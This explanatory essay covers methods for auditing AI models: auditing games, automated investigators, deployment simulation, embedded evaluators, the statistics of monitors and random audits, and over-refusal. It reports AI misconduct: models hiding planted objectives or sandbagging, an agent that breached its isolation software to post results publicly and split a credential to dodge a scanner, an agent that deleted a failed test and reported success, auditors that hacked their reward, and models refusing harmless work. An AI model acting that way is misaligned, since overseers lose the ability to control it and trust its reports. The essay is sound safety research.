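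Many of these tests need few resources. Jiang's test with a motionless robot required no AI model or specialised chips, and Jiang recommends repeating it whenever the scoring software changes. Jiang also recommends that leaderboards record which version produced each result and keep full logs of every run, so that others can rescore the same behaviour.

Passing such tests is only weak evidence that a check works. A test on a motionless robot can't reveal a mistake that occurs only when the robot moves, and people plant the kinds of faults they already have in mind. The tests also can't show that a developer is measuring the right thing. For example, a detector of algebra mistakes could pass every test while pupils stopped doing their own work.

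## Open-ended audits, deployment evidence and outside auditors

A developer can look for failures missing from the coverage table by commissioning an open-ended audit, in which an investigator searches a model for anything wrong with it. An investigator's skill is hard to judge, because an audit that finds nothing could mean a sound model or a poor search. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

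In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of hacking its reward, then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal this. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Marks and colleagues also introduced a tool that makes the model write the user's turn in a chatbot conversation instead of the assistant's. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it in the user's turn.

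In a later game, the planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Investigators who could only send prompts and read the responses failed to identify the sandbagging models. Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because people can't search again for a flaw they already know about. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as investigators.

### How an auditing agent works

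Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, is one such agent. Applied to the invented tutoring model, it would work like this:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, such as "find out whether the tutor does the homework of pupils who say they are tired".
2. An investigator model turns the seed into a realistic situation. It plays the pupil and makes up the results of any tools the tutor uses.
3. The conversation runs for several turns, with the investigator adapting to the tutor's replies, and the software saves a transcript.
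4. A judge model scores the transcript, and people or other models read the ones with the highest scores.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 seeds on each model and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour combined. Scoring bizarreness makes the search partly open-ended, because a transcript can score highly even if nobody has defined a category for what is wrong with it.

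One study compared auditing tools on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There were four versions for each behaviour, because the model learned it from either sample conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained by one of two methods not to admit it.

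The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted one.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty by changing the model's internal activity | 22.3% |
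| Many answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Many user turns written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text by the audited model | 58.0% |

A helper model prepared a varied set of prompts for the last three tools. When the investigator had to prepare the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat alone. The investigator often neglected them, and it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

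These rates are generous in one respect, because an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might use the tools better.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour and learned to hide it. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

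Repeating an audit also helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. On one model that opposed AI regulation, it succeeded once in 16 runs. At that rate, ten runs would find the behaviour about half the time, compared with about 99% of the time if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

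### What the investigator expects to find

Existing assumptions can get back into an open-ended audit through its seeds. Most of Petri's default seeds give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which wasn't among the planted behaviours. A developer can reduce this effect by taking some seeds from users' complaints or real conversations and running some audits without seeds.

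The models used to build and run an audit may also be related. In *AuditBench*, one Claude model wrote the sample conversations that taught the hidden behaviours, and another did the investigating. The study didn't test whether this made the behaviours easier or harder to find. The final judge was given the planted behaviour and only had to compare it with ten guesses. In a real audit, the judge has to decide what is concerning, so any blind spot it shares with the audited model's training matters much more.

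Investigators can also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Models steered towards honesty produced false evidence by admitting to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

### Replaying real conversations

Auditing agents invent the situations they test, but a developer can also learn from situations that arose in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing. For the fixed tests, it considers whether the results carry over to real use and whether models recognise the tests. The observation methods include monitoring of training and internal use, and a method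 called deployment simulation.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes that model's last answer and has the new model answer instead. OpenAI then counts known kinds of misbehaviour and searches for new ones. After release, it makes the same measurements on real traffic to check its predictions.

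OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used a simulation to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and recorded the predictions. For earlier models, it made the predictions after release, using older data. Across all these releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were around tenfold. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially, the simulation predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's difficult test prompts did.

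OpenAI found only one new kind of misalignment in the traffic it analysed, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. Automated auditing of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and OpenAI identified it in hindsight.

Replaying conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

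The method works poorly for rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share f of messages and the grader recognises a share g of those cases, the chance of finding at least one in n messages is about

1 − e^(−nfg).

A perfect grader checking a million messages would almost certainly find a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages, but would have only about a 10% chance of finding one that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages, so rare but severe failures still need targeted tests.

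If g is zero, adding more messages doesn't help. For example, a replay before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but a grader that rewarded whatever users like would have approved it. OpenAI also relies partly on reading models' chains of thought, so a model that hides its reasoning could escape notice.

Replayed conversations may also overlap with training data. OpenAI replayed only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. A developer that also trains on such conversations should keep the ones it replays out of the training data.

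The simulation covers one response at a time, and the earlier turns come from conversations with the old model. If a new tutor starts giving pupils the answers, the replay can show the first time it does so, but not pupils learning to expect this and asking for more.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. OpenAI reran 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5, using another model to imitate the tools so that GPT-5.5 would not act on live systems. A classifier could easily distinguish the first simulated sessions from real ones. Once the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool results, the classifier did no better than chance.

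Outside auditors rarely have a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders could therefore get a rough estimate without the developer's conversations, though they would still need access to the new model.

### Observing a model in training and limited use

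A monitor that runs throughout training can show a trend, which a single test of the finished model cannot. If a monitor catches half of all cheating and cheating rises from 2% to 6% of tasks, flags rise from 1% to 3%, so the developer can see the increase even though the flags understate the amount of cheating. But if the monitor catches only a sixth of the cheating by the end of training, flags stay at 1%. To check whether cheating stayed level or the monitor got worse, people can examine random samples of unflagged records from the beginning and end of training.

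Trends of this kind can reveal an influence of the reward that a single measurement would miss. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, cites an example from its joint work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for.

Limited release provides evidence that tests and replays can't, because people give the model new work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told it to post results from a public contest only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software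 meant to isolate it, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour, partly because earlier models gave up sooner. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When it replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more. OpenAI judged the remaining failures minor and then restored limited access. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI had improved its response to known incidents, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

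OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks before. On the same day, it linked its own agents, which were running in a separate evaluation, to the attack on Hugging Face. Even close monitoring of one group of agents may reveal nothing about those running elsewhere in the company. Employees also use a model differently from the public, so they might notice an agent escaping its restrictions long before they noticed a chatbot encouraging a distressed teenager's harmful ideas.

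### An independent team can still use the same measurements

An outside auditor is organisationally independent, so it has less reason than the developer to play down a bad result. Independence of measurement means that the audit's evidence doesn't share the reward's errors. An auditor can have either kind of independence without the other.

For example, the tutor's developer could hire a university to repeat its survey of pupils' satisfaction. The university might catch a false report or an arithmetic mistake, but its survey would have the same blind spot. If the developer's own staff compared exam results instead, they could discover that pupils were learning less, though they might be under pressure not to publish that. A university that ran the exam and controlled the report would provide both kinds of independence.

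The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that outside assessors can offer "methodological independence". They can do so only if they choose their own methods and get the access those methods require. An outside team that runs the developer's tests on the developer's chosen cases adds little new evidence about the model.

Outside auditors can also become dependent on the company they are auditing by using its tools. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. As Hall and Thompson describe in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), the team used AI to read them, at a cost of about $400,000, and was unsure whether it could trust the results. The team repeatedly asked OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limits, which suggests that it used OpenAI's models for at least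 some of the reading. In such cases, investigators could give a sample of the same transcripts to a second company's model, then read the transcripts on which the two models disagreed and some that neither had flagged.

### The case for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, with access to internal models, records and staff. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

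Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually seen a model too late. Until recently, they often tested only its final version, shortly before public release. Some of the most severe failures may happen earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo points to the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development than such testing. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and outsiders can't assess these by sending prompts. Apollo adds that models may recognise tests.

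Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it wants to do this work, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on who makes it. It is harder to say how much an outsider can understand. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but it argues that detecting scheming requires different skills, which one organisation can develop and use at several companies.

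In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. This gives each assessment a clear question and makes an unfavourable answer harder to hide. But if the developer writes all the claims, the audit can miss problems the developer left out. A company could correctly claim that its model doesn't sabotage research while nobody checks whether it flatters users. Evaluators therefore also need time to look for problems outside the claims.

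More than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, with exceptions for customers' data. They also call for several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and want evaluators to have editorial control, be protected from retaliation and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Companies could delay or redact publications only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.

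### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first group of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope or main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
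| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's task is the most direct search for blind spots, because it includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample from saved versions of the model and design its own searches and experiments. Transluce will start from OpenAI's tests, but it will examine what they fail to measure and can apply some tests of its own. Goodfire's measurements may differ greatly from the reward, but its main readers are the people who train the models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

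The main criticism concerns access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met separate commitments under a White House accord. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff, chooses which tests they see and decides whether to grant any further requests.

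Transluce has some protection against the effects of these limits. It takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

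The auditors are also limited in what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, a much broader category than the exceptions in the open letter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Apollo argues that some of the most severe failures may begin during internal use. The safety committee will receive those findings in full, but outsiders won't be able to check whether it acts on them.

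## What it costs to check many qualities at once

A developer that fills every gap in its coverage table may end up with dozens of measures. Each one takes money and time to run and can produce false positives.

### False alarms from fifty measures

Suppose the tutoring model's developer compares every update with the previous version on 50 independent measures. An alarm goes off when a score moves, in either direction, further than chance alone would move it 95% of the time. If an update is harmless, each measure stays quiet with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

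1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

On average, 2.5 alarms go off. Staff who chase two or three false alarms after every update will probably start to ignore them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the measures. Each then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. The price is that real damage also becomes harder to detect. Suppose the tutor used to overlook a pupil's wrong first step in p₁ = 10% of cases and now does so in p₂ = 13%. The number of cases the developer needs for each version is roughly

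n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate (1.96 for 5%, 3.29 for 0.1%), and z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real change (0.84 for 80%). The term in square brackets is 0.2031, and dividing it by 0.03² gives about 226. So

- at the 5% level, n ≈ 2.80² × 226, or about 1,800 cases per version
- at the 0.1% level, n ≈ 4.13² × 226, or about 3,900.

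Comparing two versions on 50 measures takes 180,000 answers at the original threshold, or 390,000 at the tighter one. A developer who tightens the threshold but keeps 1,800 cases would detect the rise only about a third of the time. Giving both versions the same questions helps, because much of the noise comes from some questions being harder than others. If the two versions' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs about half as many questions.

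Correlation between the measures makes false alarms cluster. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores are normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 62%, compared with 92% for independent measures. The average number of false alarms is still 2.5, so when any occur, there are about four on average instead of 2.7. Several alarms at once are therefore weaker evidence of a real problem than they would be if the measures were independent.

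The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5% however the 50 measures are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. The developer can find a better threshold by comparing an unchanged model with itself many times. In each comparison, the developer divides the difference on each measure by that measure's usual variation and records the largest result. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these recorded results exceed.

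A developer may also be willing to accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a method that controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For each measure, the developer calculates a p-value, the chance of a change at least as large as the one observed if the update had no effect, then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 50 measures and a target rate of 10%, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.10/50, so the limits rise in steps of 0.002 from 0.002 to 0.10. The developer finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then investigates that measure and all those ranked before it.

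Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.03, and the fifth and all later ones exceed their limits. The developer then investigates four measures, whereas Bonferroni would have flagged only one. The guarantee holds for independent measures and for many kinds of positive correlation. To extend it to every kind of correlation, the developer must divide the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5.

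This works better for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whether to block a release. It also treats all alarms alike, so a developer might set a separate, more sensitive threshold for the few qualities where a miss would do the most harm.

None of these corrections helps if a broken grader caused the alarm. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined HAL, a public leaderboard where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on an airline customer-service test. The test's grader ran only when a conversation ended in particular ways. That happened in 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. More data would only have made the gap look more certain, but it disappeared when Liu graded the ungraded conversations by the same rule.

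### AI auditors and the people who check their alarms

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it infeasible to review every agent transcript by hand for cheating, so it had language models score the transcripts against lists of known risks.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested the reliability of such AI auditors on METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People had checked 2,690 of these and found misbehaviour in 1,676. Most of the misbehaviour was artificial. METR had instructed a model to sabotage its task or hide its ability, then used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. The collection has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking.

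In METR's 2025 tests, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of the original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

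OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. There are so few natural examples that each one accounts for about a percentage point, so the difference between 98% and 95% is only about three transcripts. The same article reports that reviewers face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

This ratio depends on the base rate, the share of runs that contain misbehaviour. If 98% of cases are caught and 5% of harmless runs are flagged, the ratio implies a base rate of about 3.3%. METR warns against inferring a base rate from its dataset, because it searched for suspicious runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives more realistic figures. Of 8,600 real coding sessions, around 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained a severe case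 of overselling success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see for 100,000 sessions, with the catch and false-alarm rates unchanged:

| Sessions with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
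| 3.3% | 3,234 | 4,835 | 40% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm (an invented figure), checking all the alarms in the 2% row takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. That is less than an hour per real case, compared with 13 hours in the last row.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate needs no one to check every alarm. If the auditor flags a share m of all sessions, catches a share t of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the base rate is

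(m − f) / (t − f).

In the 2% row, the auditor flags 6.86% of sessions, and (0.0686 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05) gives the 2% base rate again. But the result is sensitive to f. If the auditor flags 6% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the same 6.86% implies a base rate of only 0.9%. People therefore still have to check a random sample of the developer's own sessions to measure the auditor's error rates on them.

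Changing the auditor's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the AI monitors it tested, and open-source monitors missed more. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) presents an economic model of regulators in which the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when human reviewers have too little time for the flagged cases. Increasing detection without increasing review capacity can then create a backlog instead of deterring violations.

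### Money, expert time and delay

When Kapoor and colleagues introduced HAL in 2025, they reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, an average of $1.84 per run. At that price, a comparison with 1,800 cases per version would cost about $6,600 for one quality, and checking 50 qualities at the stricter threshold would cost about $700,000. Single chatbot answers would cost far less, and long agent tasks much more.

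Liu found that HAL's published costs counted some model calls twice. The listed cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One set of 50 airline tasks was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. If the same error affected the $40,000 total, the true average was lower.

Reading the results can cost more than producing them. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, used $400,000 of AI analysis, and the investigators' usage limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, which is a serious fault in an auditor.

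Expert time is harder to get. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists two main difficulties with alignment audits. They take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether they have caught everything. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, six people for four months, amounts to two person-years for one kind of failure at one company. An assessment that long can't inform the release of a model due next month unless the assessors start during training.

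Repairing the tests also takes time. Liu found the HAL errors in a few days from public files, without running an agent, and reported them on 3 September 2026. The maintainers confirmed them on 7 October, which is fast for such a project. By 3 November the leaderboard had warnings beside the affected results, but nobody had recalculated the costs.

### How a held-out check wears out

A held-out check loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to make a decision.

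Suppose the check has 400 cases and the tutor's true pass rate is 80%, so chance moves the result by about 2 percentage points. Staff try 20 fixes that change which cases the tutor passes without making it any better overall. If the results are independent, the best one will average about 83.7%. Staff who keep that fix will think they have gained nearly 4 points, although nobody has trained on the cases or even read them. Reporting only whether the tutor passed slows this down but doesn't stop it. Ten pass-or-fail results have 1,024 possible combinations, and each could lead staff to a different final model.

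Dwork and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that the loss can be much slower. Their method puts a program between the analysts and the held-out data:

1. The analysts ask for a result, such as a model's average score.
2. The program calculates it on both the data they already have and the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the result from the data the analysts already have. They learn almost nothing about the held-out cases.
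4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out result with some random noise, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.

The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided only a limited number of those questions reveal a large difference. Once that limit is reached, the developer needs new cases.

This guarantee assumes that both sets of data are random samples from the same population. A held-out safety check usually differs from the routine tests on purpose, so the results would often disagree for legitimate reasons and soon use up the budget. The tutor's developer could avoid this by randomly splitting real pupils' questions into two halves, letting staff work directly with one and query the other only through the program. Because of the added noise, the hidden half needs more questions for the same precision.

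### The temptation to train on whatever blocks a release

When a measure can block a release, staff have a strong reason to get the model to pass it. If all 50 measures could block a release at the 5% level, together they would block 92% of harmless updates. The quickest way to pass a failed measure is often to train on cases like the ones the model failed, and Claude Sonnet 4's results on the honeypots show how much that can improve a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. False alarms make this worse because staff have no real fault to fix.

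A developer could let only a few measures block a release, pair each of them with a held-out version, and treat the other measures as reasons to investigate. But people can override a warning that can't block a release by itself, as OpenAI did when its expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

### Refusing too much

Some pairs of measures conflict, so no update can improve both. In the best-measured example, models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

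*XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its original system prompt and 14% without it. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) compared many models and found that those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation of about 0.9).

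These models are old, but the problem still affects new ones, including the models that might carry out audits. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to classify the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have worked, though it would have made the comparison with METR's results less direct.

Choosing between two versions of a model requires deciding how much of one quality to give up for another. As an invented example, suppose each version receives a million requests, and the stricter one refuses 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but also 8% of harmless ones instead of 3%. If 0.1% of the requests are harmful, the stricter model prevents 40 more harmful answers and wrongly refuses 49,950 more harmless requests. It is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 1,250 wrong refusals. If 5% of requests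 are harmful, that threshold drops to about 24.

Tests can measure refusal rates, and monitoring can measure the share of requests that are harmful. How bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrong refusal is a judgement, and it will differ between instructions for a weapon and a rude joke. A rule that no measure may ever fall still involves a judgement, because one quality can fall while the total rises, as in the recommender example, and the rule gives the current balance priority over every other. A developer can at least write down the relative weights before seeing the results, so that nobody chooses them to justify a launch.

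### Spending less without leaving permanent gaps

Developers can send only suspicious cases to expensive reviewers. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, the first AI auditor flags 6,860 of 100,000 sessions. Suppose a stronger model rereads those sessions and confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Human reviewers then receive 2,009 cases, of which 88% are real.

The saving depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If it repeats half of the first model's false alarms, people receive 4,214 cases. The two stages together also miss 236 of the 2,000 real cases, including 40 that the second stage can't recover because the first never flagged them. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions gives limited protection. If people read 500 and find nothing, up to about 0.6% of unflagged sessions, or some 560, could still contain misbehaviour.

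Screening one transcript at a time can also miss some violations, even with better models. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations become visible only when someone analyses several transcripts together. A misuse campaign, for instance, may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The developer may therefore need to group sessions by user or project before deciding which to discard.

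A small specialised auditor can reduce computing costs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their first attempts failed because the auditor hacked its reward, manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better. The false-positive rate stayed low only when the training included models with nothing planted, which made up half of the training in the best version.

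Testing fewer qualities at a time also reduces the number of answers needed. If the tutor's developer checks 10 of the 50 for each update, it can allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and still keep the total near 5%. It then needs about 3,000 cases per quality for each version, or 60,000 answers in all instead of 390,000. However, damage can take longer to detect. Random selection takes five updates on average to reach a damaged quality, and has an 11% chance of missing it for ten. A fixed rotation reaches every quality within five updates, but staff know which qualities the next test will leave out. Shuffling the order within each cycle keeps the selection mostly unpredictable and still tests every quality once per cycle.

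Rotating checks between updates is a poor choice for a failure that could do great harm within one update. A developer can compare checks by multiplying the chance of the failure, its harm and the chance that the check would catch it, then dividing by the cost of the check. Suppose an irritating tone has a 20% chance of appearing and a harm of 1, and the check catches it 80% of the time. That gives 0.16 before dividing by cost. Dangerous advice to a distressed pupil might have a 1% chance of appearing, a harm of 500 and a check that catches it 40% of the time, which gives 2. If both checks cost the same, the second is worth 12.5 times as much, even though the failure is less likely and the check misses a larger share of cases.

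The harm numbers are rough judgements, and this method gives no weight to failures nobody has thought of. Some of the budget therefore has to go to open-ended audits, whose value nobody can calculate in advance.

### When rare random audits are enough

Random audits sample behaviour, and they may also deter an agent that expects them from breaking the rules. Gans and Holden show that auditing a small share of tasks can deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer must be able to set a penalty larger than the credit for the task.

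In a simplified version, an agent gains g from a violation, the developer audits a share a of tasks, an audit detects the violation with probability d despite any concealment, and the penalty is F. The violation doesn't pay when adF > g, so the developer needs

a > g / (dF).

With a gain of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 100, auditing just over 2% of tasks makes the expected penalty exceed the gain. Lawmakers can't raise penalties on people without limit, because people have limited wealth and can refuse to take part. A developer who writes an agent's reward faces neither restriction.

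Audits don't deter cheating if erasing the evidence only slightly reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.2, the agent still gains 0.8 by cheating, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The developer then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

An agent that can find out which tasks the developer will audit also defeats rare audits. Suppose it can learn this at a cost of r. It behaves on the audited tasks and cheats on the rest, for an average gain of (1 − a)g − r. To make that unprofitable, the developer needs

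a ≥ 1 − r/g.

If finding out whether a task will be audited lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and cheating raises it by 1, the developer must audit at least 90% of tasks to deter cheating, and a larger penalty doesn't lower this minimum. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the audits after the agent has acted, or by a random process the agent can't observe.

Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the Hugging Face incident. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, which met one of the conditions. But the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task, and those that believed they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. OpenAI had also set the grader in advance, so the agents could benefit from studying it.

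Very large penalties also make false alarms more harmful, as with Baum's imperfect monitor. If 5% of audits of honest work end in a false alarm, an honest agent facing a penalty of 100 points and a 2% audit rate loses an average of 0.1 points per task. Gans and Holden also assume an agent that understands the audit policy and responds to it. A chatbot that flatters users because training favoured flattery may not be weighing the risk of detection, and random audits only sample such failures without deterring them. Auditing 2% of 100,000 sessions would find about 40 cases of a fault that affects 2% of sessions, but would have only an 18% chance of including even one case of a fault that affects one session in 10,000.

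### The price of a missed failure

Nobody has estimated the financial cost of the rash decisions that the sycophantic GPT-4o update may have encouraged. A sycophancy test with 1,800 cases per version would have cost less than the $6,600 estimated for agent runs, although staff would also have had to write the cases and check the grader. OpenAI already knew that this failure was possible, and even a small chance of preventing the launch would have justified the cost of the test.

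Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent $400,000 on AI analysis, which would have paid for about 217,000 agent runs at HAL's average price. The $400,000 excludes the investigators' time, OpenAI's own response and the cost to Hugging Face. The extra test runs might not have prevented the attack, since it happened during a test. Some of the money might have been better spent on giving people time to investigate the 27 June alert.

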